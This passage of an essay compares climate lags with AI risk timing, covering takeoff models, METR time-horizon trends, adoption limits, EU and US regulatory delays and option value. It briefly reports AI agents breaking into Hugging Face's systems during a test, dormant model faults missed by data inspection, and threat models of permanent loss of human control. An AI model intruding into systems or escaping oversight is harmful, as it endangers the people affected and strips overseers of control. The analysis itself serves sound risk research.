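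Jedlička is probably right that people will resist. Kulveit and colleagues consider this but argue that companies' growing wealth would help them shape policy and public opinion in their favour. The disagreement is largely about timing. Resistance is much more likely to work while companies and governments still need people's labour, but neither paper establishes whether it would come early enough. Jedlička's argument is stronger for changes that people can see coming, such as mass unemployment, than for a slow decline in how much their votes matter.

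### Why carbon dioxide is easier to monitor

Scientists can measure carbon dioxide and estimate the warming it will cause before that warming arrives, but a hidden AI harm often has neither a measured cause nor a trusted way to calculate its effect.

Nobody has a tool that counts the dormant faults in a model, and experiments by Clarke and colleagues show that inspecting the training data can miss them. To track gradual disempowerment, governments could count the decisions AI makes, but nobody can calculate from that number how much influence humans have lost.

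People can still compare what happens with and without AI, as the studies of colonoscopy and persuasion did. The comparison requires a group that doesn't use AI or a record from before it arrived, but no theory of how the harm works. If the Polish centres had started recording detection rates only after they introduced the tool, they would have seen a rate of 22.4% and had no reason to think it had fallen. As more workplaces adopt AI, fewer remain for comparison, so anyone who wants to detect a slow change needs to start measuring before AI is in general use.

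## Whether the worst outcomes arrive slowest or fastest

Nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond to carbon dioxide, or how much AI will speed up its own development. Both therefore have many possible futures, some much worse than others, and these may take different amounts of time to arrive. People will have the most time to correct a mistake when it matters most if the worst futures arrive slowest, and the least time if they arrive fastest.

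Whether worse outcomes come with longer or shorter lags across these possible futures depends on where the lag ends. It can end when most of the eventual change has happened, or when the change reaches a fixed level, such as 1.5°C of warming. The same planet can have a long lag by one of these measures and a short lag by the other.

### Strong feedback and slow warming

A doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by about 1.2°C if nothing else changed. But warming has effects that add to it, such as more water vapour in the air. If these feedbacks supply a share f of the total warming, then

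climate sensitivity = 1.2°C / (1 − f)

Roe and Bauman (2012), in *Climate sensitivity*, use an average of 0.65 for the feedback factor f, with a standard deviation of 0.13. An f of 0.65 gives a sensitivity of 3.4°C. Lowering f by 0.13 reduces the sensitivity by 0.9°C, but raising it by the same amount adds 2.0°C, and at 0.91 the sensitivity is above 13°C. Such high values are unlikely but hard to rule out. Economists call this long stretch of small probabilities a fat tail. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that it could dominate climate policy if extreme warming does enough damage.

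Roe and Bauman object that the greatest warming would take the longest to arrive. When feedback is strong, each degree of warming sends little extra heat to space, so the planet has to warm a lot before it regains balance. Meanwhile, the ocean keeps absorbing heat to ever greater depths. As a result, the adjustment time, in which about 63% of the warming takes place, grows with the square of the climate sensitivity. If it is 50 years for a sensitivity of 1.5°C, it is 5,000 years for 15°C.

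The square comes from the way heat spreads downwards. In the two-layer model the deep ocean has a fixed size. If heat instead diffuses into ever deeper water, it reaches a depth proportional to √t after t years, so the water it has warmed has a heat capacity of B√t, where B is a constant. The adjustment time is roughly this heat capacity divided by λ, the extra heat the planet loses to space per degree:

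t = B√t / λ, and therefore t = B²/λ²

Halving λ doubles the eventual warming and makes the adjustment time four times as long.

The table applies this to a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide, assuming heat moves through the ocean only by diffusion. The diffusion rate is set so that a sensitivity of 1.5°C gives 50 years.

| Climate sensitivity | Adjustment time | Warming after 50 years | Warming after 200 years | Time to reach 1.5°C |
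|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 50 years | 0.9°C | 1.2°C | Never quite |
| 3°C | 200 years | 1.3°C | 1.9°C | 76 years |
| 6°C | 800 years | 1.6°C | 2.7°C | 40 years |
| 15°C | 5,000 years | 1.9°C | 3.4°C | 30 years |

The worst case, a planet with a climate sensitivity of 15°C, takes the longest to finish warming but is the first to reach 1.5°C or any other fixed temperature. For a threshold such as the one for the Greenland ice sheet, the time taken to reach the threshold temperature matters more than the time taken to finish warming.

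The ocean keeps differences in warming small for a long time. In the table, eventual warming varies tenfold, but warming after 50 years varies only twofold. A very sensitive planet is therefore hard to recognise, since after 50 years it is only a few tenths of a degree warmer than one with a sensitivity of 6°C.

Even unlimited feedback doesn't remove this delay. At f = 1, warming causes no extra heat loss, so the temperature never settles. But the planet still gains only the original 4 watts per square metre, which must heat a great deal of water. Roe and Bauman's most extreme case uses a slightly higher value, f = 1.04, and still takes about 250 years to reach 6°C.

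### How much to pay to avoid the damage

Roe and Bauman then asked what share of their consumption people should be willing to give up to avoid the damage from warming. Following Weitzman, they assumed that consumption grows by 2% a year and that extra money matters less to richer people, so they discounted future losses by 6% a year. They tried two versions of the damage. In the mild one, 2°C of warming costs about 1% of consumption. In the steep one, 6°C costs half of all consumption and 12°C costs 99%.

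| Cause of warming | Mild damage | Steep damage |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden doubling of carbon dioxide | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| High emissions until 2100 | 0.3% | About 40% |

In the extreme case, warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide destroys more than half of consumption in year 250. People would still be 66 times as rich as today, compared with 141 times without warming. Roe and Bauman conclude that the present generation should not give up more than 1% of its consumption for such wealthy descendants.

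With high emissions, the forcing reaches about 8 watts per square metre by 2100, twice the forcing from a doubling of CO2. Median warming by then is 4°C, with a range of about 3 to 8°C. Roe and Bauman argue that the 40% comes from strong forcing combined with steep damage, and not from the fat tail, because the ocean prevents the tail from developing in time.

That distinction is narrower than it sounds. In the median case, damage never exceeds about 10% of consumption, so most of the 40% must come from futures worse than the median. Roe and Bauman accept that planets with high sensitivity contribute to the 40%, because those planets are already hotter by 2100, but they object to calling this a fat tail, since the range of temperatures in 2100 is fairly symmetrical.

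The figure of under 1% depends on economic assumptions as much as on the ocean. At a discount rate of 6% a year, a dollar lost in 250 years counts for less than a millionth of a dollar lost today, so almost any disaster that far ahead counts for very little. In *Confronting Deep and Persistent Climate Uncertainty*, Wagner and Zeckhauser (2018) accept that high sensitivity takes longer to have its full effect, but point out that the economic importance of this delay depends on the discount rate. They add that uncertainty about the right rate is a reason to use one that declines over time. Anyone who doubts that people will be 141 times richer in 250 years has little reason to accept the figure of under 1%.

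### A faster ocean

How long the ocean delays warming is uncertain. In *Tall tales and Fat tails*, Calel, Stainforth and Dietz examine the effective heat capacity, which is the energy needed to warm the surface by one degree. DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate, in effect assumes 1.8 billion joules per square metre. Observations from the late twentieth century allow a range from below 0.2 billion to above 1.7 billion, so warming in DICE is at the slow end.

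A planet with a lower heat capacity warms faster but reaches the same final temperature. For a while, a planet with moderate sensitivity and low heat capacity can be hotter than one with high sensitivity and high heat capacity.

Calel and colleagues used DICE to value a policy that keeps carbon dioxide below 500 parts per million. They ran the model 400 years ahead with 100,000 values of climate sensitivity, and repeated this for three shapes of the fat tail. Below 4.5°C the three are identical. The table gives the policy's value with steep damage, as a permanent percentage increase in consumption:

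| Tail of climate sensitivity | Heat capacity 1.8 | Heat capacity 1.2 | Heat capacity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinnest | 0.47% | 0.80% | 1.26% |
| Middle | 0.75% | 1,996% | 49,630% |
| Fattest | 76.7% | 438,800% | 7,574,000% |

The largest figures are not sensible estimates of a policy's value. In some of the simulated futures, warming reduces consumption to almost nothing, and the formula gives this such a large loss that those few futures outweigh all the others. With DICE's usual, milder damage and its usual heat capacity, the value stays between 0.31% and 0.35% whichever tail Calel and colleagues use. The table does show that a faster-warming ocean brings catastrophic warming within 400 years in many more of the simulated futures.

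Roe and Bauman write that plausible changes to the ocean in their model make little difference, while Calel and colleagues treat a threefold change in heat capacity as plausible. Most of their disagreement about physics is over how large a change is plausible. If Roe and Bauman are right about the ocean, the futures that eventually warm the most also take the longest to finish warming. If the heat capacity could be much lower, the worst futures of the next few centuries include some in which warming is both fast and extreme.

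### Takeoff and the growth of AI software

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how quickly AI might advance from roughly human level to far beyond it, a transition he called the takeoff. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Governments could pass laws during a slow takeoff, see how they work and amend them. A moderate takeoff would leave time to react but little time to learn from mistakes, and in a fast one people could rely only on what they had prepared beforehand. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was the least likely.

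His reason was feedback. Once AI does most of the work of improving AI, each improvement makes the next one easier to find, unless the remaining problems become harder even faster. A small model can show when this happens. Let A be the quality of AI software and R the total research done so far. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so research proceeds in proportion to the quality of the software:

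dR/dt = A

Suppose also that whenever R doubles, A doubles r times, so that A = Rʳ. The growth rate of the software is then

(dA/dt)/A = r × A^(1 − 1/r)

and each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) take:

| r | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
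| 0.7 | 35% longer | 53 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years |

Stronger feedback speeds up AI in this model but lengthens the climate's adjustment time. A climate with f below 1 moves towards a balance, and feedback slows it by weakening the heat loss that brings it there. The software has no balance to move towards. A climate with f above 1 would have none either, and stronger feedback would make it run away faster.

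However, stronger feedback brings any fixed level sooner, whether that is 1.5°C of warming or a thousandfold improvement in software. The effect is much larger for software. Raising climate sensitivity from 3°C to 15°C cuts the time to reach 1.5°C from 76 years to 30, while raising r from 0.7 to 2 cuts the time for a thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) from 53 years to about three.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, estimated the strength of this feedback in 2025. Their median estimate of r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and they assume r falls as software approaches its limits. Once AI can do all AI research, they estimate a chance of about 60% that it would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. Progress is faster here than in the table for r = 1.2 because automation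 would speed up research immediately, so the first doubling would take much less than a year.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models likewise predict many years of progress within months. These estimates all rely heavily on judgement, because AI does not yet do all the research anywhere. Forethought's range for r also includes values below 1, which would mean that progress slows down.

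### What could act as AI's ocean

Feedback can't reduce the amount of heat the ocean must absorb for each degree of warming. AI progress would be delayed in the same way only if each improvement required something that AI couldn't speed up.

Computing power may limit how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, eight for thinking and programming and two for experiments that run on chips. If AI does the eight weeks' work in a day, the project still takes 15 days, so research goes about 4.7 times as fast. Even a more capable AI couldn't make it more than five times as fast without also shortening the experiments.

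Better software may get the same information from smaller experiments. AI's feedback would then weaken the constraint that was slowing it, whereas the heat needed to warm water can't be reduced. But computing power is already a large expense. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

Factories and physical experiments are harder to speed up. A chip factory takes years to build, and a drug trial can't finish until patients' bodies have had time to respond. These delays would limit how fast AI changes medicine or industry, but they would limit a takeoff in software much less, as long as the chips already in use are enough to continue the research.

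Good judgement may also be slow to develop. Developers train models by trial and error on problems such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. This works less well when an answer takes months to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The best recent models still came out as "borderline above the bar" on this work, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

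### Evidence on the pace of AI research

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically need for the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) reports that the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

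In the growth model, the doubling time shrinks when r is above 1. A shrinking doubling time doesn't prove there is feedback, though, because over the same period companies also bought far more chips and found better ways to train models.

The trend in METR's time horizons seems solid. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only about four months of progress at the present pace.

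More direct evidence of this feedback comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

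That last finding is the most relevant to whether anything slows AI as the ocean slows warming, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including, Mowshowitz notes, the analysis of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. A bottleneck may also go unnoticed until research speeds up enough to reach it.

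OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the success of AI agents on the company's real research tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share that they completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

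These agents failed at more than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours, although METR's tests gave the best public models a horizon of up to 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that, for tasks AI completes 80% of the time, extrapolations from METR's chart give lengths 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. Naam concludes that real work is much messier than the tests and that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rely on the wrong data.

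Naam is right about the level, but OpenAI's figures show rapid improvement. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. Unless staff had begun to give them easier work, the length of tasks they could complete at the same success rate more than doubled in seven months. The gap is a factor of 33, or about five doublings, which take a year and a half at METR's current pace and three years at the older one. It therefore looks more like a delay than a barrier. The delay would be longer if Naam is also right that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

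### Adoption as a limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if its methods improve quickly. After researchers invent a method, companies have to build products with it, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity at first, because owners replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged their buildings and work around many small motors.

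AI adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and regulators want evidence that a system is reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to leave time to find faults while the harm is still limited. If they are right, organisations delay AI's effects much as the ocean delays warming, and better AI does little to speed up adoption.

The argument is strong for harms that depend on people choosing to use AI, but weaker for harms to people who made no such choice. Hugging Face, for example, had not adopted the agents that broke into its systems. Adoption is also likely to be quickest in AI research, because the companies that build the models are the first to use them. The software feedback could therefore run for some time inside a few companies while hospitals and factories changed very little.

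Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an AI system's power depends on the access people give it as well as its intelligence, and that defenders can use AI too. Limits on access work if they hold, but OpenAI's limits failed in the Hugging Face case.

Companies could also slow AI down deliberately. According to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Unlike the ocean's delay, this delay would last only as long as the companies kept to it.

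### Speed and severity

Fast AI harms are not always severe. PocketOS, for example, got its database back. People worry most that a fast takeoff would lead to a permanent loss of human control over AI. Speed makes this more likely because it leaves less time to correct mistakes.

Slow change could lead to the same outcome through gradual disempowerment. People would have far more time to correct the mistake than in a fast takeoff, but they might not recognise it until they could no longer correct it. So the worst AI outcomes may not be the fastest, even if stronger feedback makes AI improve faster.

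A fast takeoff could also be more dangerous than slower development and still account for less of the total risk. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 20% probability and leads to permanent loss of control in 30% of cases, while slower development has an 80% probability and leads to it in 10%. The fast takeoff then contributes 6 percentage points of risk and slower development contributes 8. At those rates of loss of control, a fast takeoff contributes more risk only if its probability is above 25%, and nobody can yet show whether it is.

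## How long governments and the public take to respond

OpenAI can now stop a research job within 35 seconds of an order, but governments take years to change what companies may do. Most of the warming from an emission arrives within about a decade, and the political delay on climate change has lasted far longer than that. By the time a law about AI applies, companies may have replaced the systems that lawmakers had in mind.

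### Climate policy since 1958

| Year | Event | Years since 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Continuous measurement of carbon dioxide begins at Mauna Loa, Hawaii | 0 |
| 1979 | Charney and colleagues estimate the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide | 21 |
| 1992 | Governments agree the United Nations climate convention | 34 |
| 1995 | The IPCC concludes that the evidence suggests a human influence on the climate | 37 |
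| 2015 | Governments adopt the Paris Agreement | 57 |
| 2025 | Fossil fuel emissions reach a new record | 67 |

The US government had an estimate of the coming warming in 1979, so the problem had been detected by then at the latest. The response has taken 47 years so far. Governments agreed the UN climate convention in 1992, three years before the IPCC attributed climate change to people, so they acted before the evidence was complete. But the convention set no binding limits on emissions, and under the Paris Agreement each country chooses its own target.

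The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* puts this year's concentration of carbon dioxide at 427.7 parts per million, 54% above the pre-industrial level. More than 60% of that increase has occurred since the 1979 review.

Fossil emissions reached a record high in 2025, according to Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025*. The Global Carbon Project expects them to fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. But emissions from deforestation and other land use have risen, so total emissions are on track to grow from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes, the most in any year, according to Katz-Rosene's *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* (2026).

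The response has helped slow the growth in total emissions to 0.3% a year over the past decade, from 1.7% a year in the decade before. But warming stops only when emissions get close to zero, and the power stations and factories that burn fossil fuels last for decades.

### How long emission cuts take to show

Samset, Fuglestvedt and Lund (2020), in *Delayed emergence of a global temperature response after emission mitigation*, calculated how long it would take to see the effect of a sharp cut in emissions on global temperature. They used a simple climate model to project temperatures with and without a cut starting in 2020, and added natural variability from 32 runs of a full climate model. They counted the effect as visible once a standard statistical test could tell the two temperature records apart in at least 21 of the 32 cases.

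The table gives the number of years from 2020 until that happens. The baseline is a world of moderate emissions that warms by about 2.4°C by the end of the century.

| Emissions cut | All emissions stop in 2020 | Emissions fall by 5% a year | Emissions follow a path broadly in line with the Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 13 years | 24 years | 27 years |
| Methane | 19 years | 35 years | 30 years |
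| Soot | 8 years | 28 years | 63 years |
| Sulphur dioxide | 6 years | 30 years | 32 years |

The climate's inertia is only part of the reason the effect of emissions cuts takes so long to see. Cutting emissions by 5% a year avoids little carbon dioxide at first, and the avoided warming must grow before it can be distinguished from natural temperature swings of around 0.2°C. People also can't observe how warm the world would have been without the cuts.

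The emission cuts that produce detectable results soonest do the least to limit warming. Ending all soot emissions avoids only 0.09°C of warming by 2100, compared with 1.05°C for ending carbon dioxide emissions. Ending sulphur emissions has a detectable effect after six years, but that effect is to warm the planet.

This delay weakens the political feedback that keeps a successful policy going. Suppose a government began to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 5% a year in 2020 and faced an election every four years. Voters would pay for the cuts from the start, but the government would face six elections before the temperature record showed a benefit.

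The temperature record might even make the policy look like a failure. Samset and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Jochem Marotzke, who examined 100 simulations of a world with strong emission cuts. In more than a third of them, the world warmed faster from 2021 to 2035 than from 2006 to 2020. Opponents could then cite the measured warming, which supporters could rebut only with models. Samset and colleagues warn of a backlash against policies that appear not to work. The same delay would protect a government that falsely claimed to have cut emissions, since no one could tell from temperatures for decades.

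How soon people can detect the effect of emissions cuts depends partly on how they look for it. Tebaldi and Friedlingstein's *Delayed detection of climate mitigation benefits* (2013) also found a delay of 25 to 30 years, using global average temperature. Samset, Zhou and colleagues' *Earlier emergence of a temperature response to mitigation by filtering annual variability* later used sea-surface temperatures to remove some of the natural variability, and detected the effect of strong cuts sooner.

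A newer method shortens the wait much further. In *Climate mitigation benefits emerge within a decade*, Shmuel, Schwind and colleagues (2026) trained a machine-learning model to distinguish low from intermediate emissions using simulated monthly temperature maps. It needed 9 ± 6 years, because it used regional patterns that disappear in a global average. With data from only the land area of the four highest-emitting countries, it needed 13 years.

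If real temperatures behave like the simulated ones, scientists could know within two or three election cycles whether emission cuts are working. This would probably help governments more than it would increase public support, because voters would have to trust a computer analysis of a pattern they can't see themselves.

Samset and colleagues advise people to watch emissions and concentrations instead, because these respond sooner. Emissions figures also need careful interpretation. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives a range for 2026 from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%, so a fall is not yet certain. The Global Carbon Project attributes the drop in oil emissions mainly to the energy shock from the conflict in Iran, which climate policy did not cause.

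### The EU AI Act from proposal to application

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many of the Act's obligations concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or controls part of a medical device. Parliament and member states adopted the Act in June 2024 and first amended it in July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

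| Date | Step | Years since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| June 2024 | The EU adopts it | 3.1 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 3.3 |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply | 3.8 |
| August 2026 | Original date for high-risk uses such as hiring | 5.3 |
| December 2027 | New date for those uses | 6.6 |
| August 2028 | New date for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 7.3 |

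According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the amendment to the EU AI Act postponed the rules for high-risk uses by 16 months and those for products by 12 months. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these rules would have applied.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the amendment, attributes the delay to late preparation. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were not ready, and neither were some of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Enforcing the obligations anyway would have cost companies more and might have achieved little. But the decision also shows that response time includes the wait between passing a law and applying it. The Act's main rules on high-risk uses will start to apply more than three years after the Act entered into force.

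Some systems will be exempt from the rules for longer. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the obligations until it significantly changes the design. A developer that replaces its model every few months would soon lose this exemption, while a manufacturer whose equipment stays the same for ten years could keep it for that long.

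### Federal law in the United States

The US Congress has not yet agreed on a general law for advanced AI, so its response time is still unknown. Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote the industry by September 2026. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate but not certain to pass a law quickly.

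According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), Congress could plausibly pass only one AI measure before the November elections, a weak one on electricity costs. Any bill that hasn't passed when a new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

In a June 2026 draft, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If the override took effect before federal rules were ready, companies could spend part of the three years under neither state nor federal AI rules.

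### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 countries, describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, on limited evidence, their rules may turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, it may come too late for them to protect people.

A long response time makes it riskier both to legislate early and to wait. If a law takes six and a half years to apply, lawmakers have to choose its main features using evidence that will be six and a half years old by then. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act said little about general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, and lawmakers had to add rules for them during the negotiations. If lawmakers instead wait until a harm is well established, the law will not apply until six and a half years after that.

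Climate policy has faced an easier version of the dilemma. A limit on carbon dioxide written in 1979 would still apply to the right gas today, and the physics behind it would still be correct. Governments in 1979 could reasonably have disagreed about how strict to make it, but they had little reason to fear that new technology would make it irrelevant within five years.

### What a two-year delay adds

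Suppose governments take 24 months longer than they need to. Human-caused warming is now increasing by about 0.27°C per decade, according to Climate Change Tracker, so two more years at that rate add

0.27°C × 2/10 = 0.05°C.

About 0.04°C of this comes from carbon dioxide, and most of that warming will still be there a century later.

AI time horizons, the lengths of the tasks that models complete half the time, have been doubling about every 3.6 months. Over the same 24 months they would grow by a factor of

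2^(24/3.6) = 2^6.7 ≈ 100.

The best public models reached up to 27 hours in November 2026. A hundred times that is 2,700 hours, or about 16 months of full-time work.

| Delay | Added warming | Growth in time horizons if they double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.01°C | 3-fold | 2-fold |
| 16 months, as for the EU's high-risk uses | 0.04°C | 22-fold | 5-fold |
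| 24 months | 0.05°C | 100-fold | 11-fold |

A time horizon measures a model's ability, not the harm it does, so a hundredfold increase doesn't imply a hundredfold increase in damage and may bring none. The trend also may not hold for two more years. At the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025, the time horizon would grow 11-fold over that period, and a shortage of chips could slow growth further.

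The two results show how far conditions can change while a government deliberates, but not which delay does more harm. After two years the planet is 0.05°C warmer, and a climate law drafted at the start needs almost no revision. An AI law that required developers to test models on day-long tasks could be badly out of date by then, even at the slower rate of growth.

### Whether climate experience helps with AI

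*Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a climate campaigner, argues that people working on AI safety can avoid some of the climate movement's mistakes. One was to treat 1.5°C of warming as a point of no return, so when 2024 became the first full year above it, campaigners had to explain that the cause was not lost. The author suspects that debates about exactly when human-level AI will arrive are similar, and recommends preparations that would help under several forecasts.

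According to the essay, it is also unfortunate that campaigners long treated adaptation (preparing for the effects of warming) as surrender. The essay cites researchers at the organisation GovAI, who argue that controlling which AI systems exist becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. On that view, society needs to prepare for harmful uses as well as try to prevent them.

This advice seems to transfer well because backups and emergency plans help however fast the technology moves. They can also give people more time to correct a mistake, as Railway's stored copies did for PocketOS.

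The author is more doubtful about copying the way climate scientists won over policymakers, because they spent years building a consensus and there may not be time to do that for AI. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had argued more strongly in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) that climate change took decades to acknowledge and confront, and that decades could be too long for AI.

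In the case of climate change, 37 years passed between the first measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa and the IPCC's finding of human influence on the climate. There is good reason to avoid a similar delay with AI, and AI governance need not be as slow. Climate change has billions of emitters, while only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, so once a government has decided on a rule, it has far fewer people to reach. But AI offers benefits that fossil fuels never did, such as possible cures for disease, which makes restraint harder to argue for.

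### Whether visible harm is easier to govern

Fast harm might be easier to govern than slow harm because everyone can see it. Some cases support this. On 10 June 2010, five weeks after the Flash Crash, the US markets regulator approved automatic trading pauses for individual large shares. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in May 1985, and in September 1987 governments agreed to limit the gases responsible.

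EU lawmakers similarly moved quickly against an AI harm with identifiable victims. The amendment that postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, giving companies more time to deal with less obvious faults such as bias, also banned AI systems for making realistic sexual images of people without their consent. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, the ban has applied since 2 December 2026, only about a year after the Commission proposed the amendment.

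But the public had known about that harm for years. An app called DeepNude was producing fake nude pictures of women in 2019, so the response looks quick only if measured from the amendment.

Other visible harms have led to little action. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the floods in Pakistan in 2022 and the European heatwaves of 2026. In *The Catastrophe We Prefer to Imagine*, Prideaux (2026) describes how floods in Nepal left the headlines before most people had noticed them, while acquaintances discussed the chance that AI would wipe out humanity.

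The campaigner saw the same thing happen after the intrusion into Hugging Face. People were shocked, then some pointed out that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards for the test, and then news coverage turned to other subjects. The essay cites the writer Roman Krznaric, who argues that rapid change needs a crisis, a movement that challenges those in power, and ideas ready to replace what exists. The campaigner thinks AI governance has plenty of ideas but no broad movement yet.

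Visible harm can shorten detection time, but response time still depends on the cost of the remedy and on how much of it is ready. The cases of quick action had advantages besides visibility. The trading pauses were cheap, and exchanges already had the technology. Few companies made the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and chemists had described the danger in 1974, 11 years before British scientists reported the hole. A heatwave is just as visible, but the remedy for climate change requires changing most of the world's energy supply.

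Even the quickest of these responses came after the harm. The trading pauses introduced in June 2010 could protect people in the next crash, but they could not help investors who had sold shares for a cent on 6 May. If the first serious AI failure were a permanent loss of human control, people would have no later chance to apply what they had learned.

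## Whether to wait for more evidence

Governments that face the evidence dilemma have to decide whether to act now or wait. Waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime and can still act on it. Economists have worked out how to value waiting, but for AI most of the numbers they need are guesses.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, both from 1974, independently argued that being able to choose later has value in itself if people will know more by then. People who leave land wild this year can still build on it next year, but once they build, they cannot easily make it wild again. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open "option value", and a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves it out.

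Suppose that a new technology would yield a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but has a probability of 0.1 of being harmful. If it is harmful, the result over both periods is a loss of 20 if people correct the mistake in time and a loss of 300 if they don't. Starting now is then worth

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16 if people can correct the mistake, and

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 300 = −12 if they cannot.

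People could instead wait for one period. If they learn during that time whether the technology is safe, they start only if it is, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If they learn nothing, they face the same risk of losing 300 with only one period of benefits left. Starting then would be worth −21, so it is better never to start, which is worth 0.

| | Start now | Wait and learn the truth | Wait and learn nothing |
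|---|---|---|---|
| People can correct the mistake | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| People cannot correct the mistake | −12 | 9 | 0 |

People should start at once if they can correct a mistake later, even though waiting would reveal the truth. Waiting is best when they could not correct it, but only because of what they learn in the meantime.

Most real cases lie between the two rows. If people have a probability c of correcting the mistake in time, starting now is worth 28c − 12. The case for waiting is weaker when people expect to learn less from it. Starting now is better than waiting if c is above 75% when people are sure to learn the truth by waiting, above 59% when they have an even chance of learning it, and above 43% when they will learn nothing.

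### Precautions that people cannot take back

A precaution can also be irreversible. A government that replaces its coal-fired power stations can't recover the money if the climate turns out to be less sensitive than it feared. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (2000) weighs this sunk cost, which is a reason to wait, against the "sunk benefit" of preventing lasting damage, which is a reason to act early.

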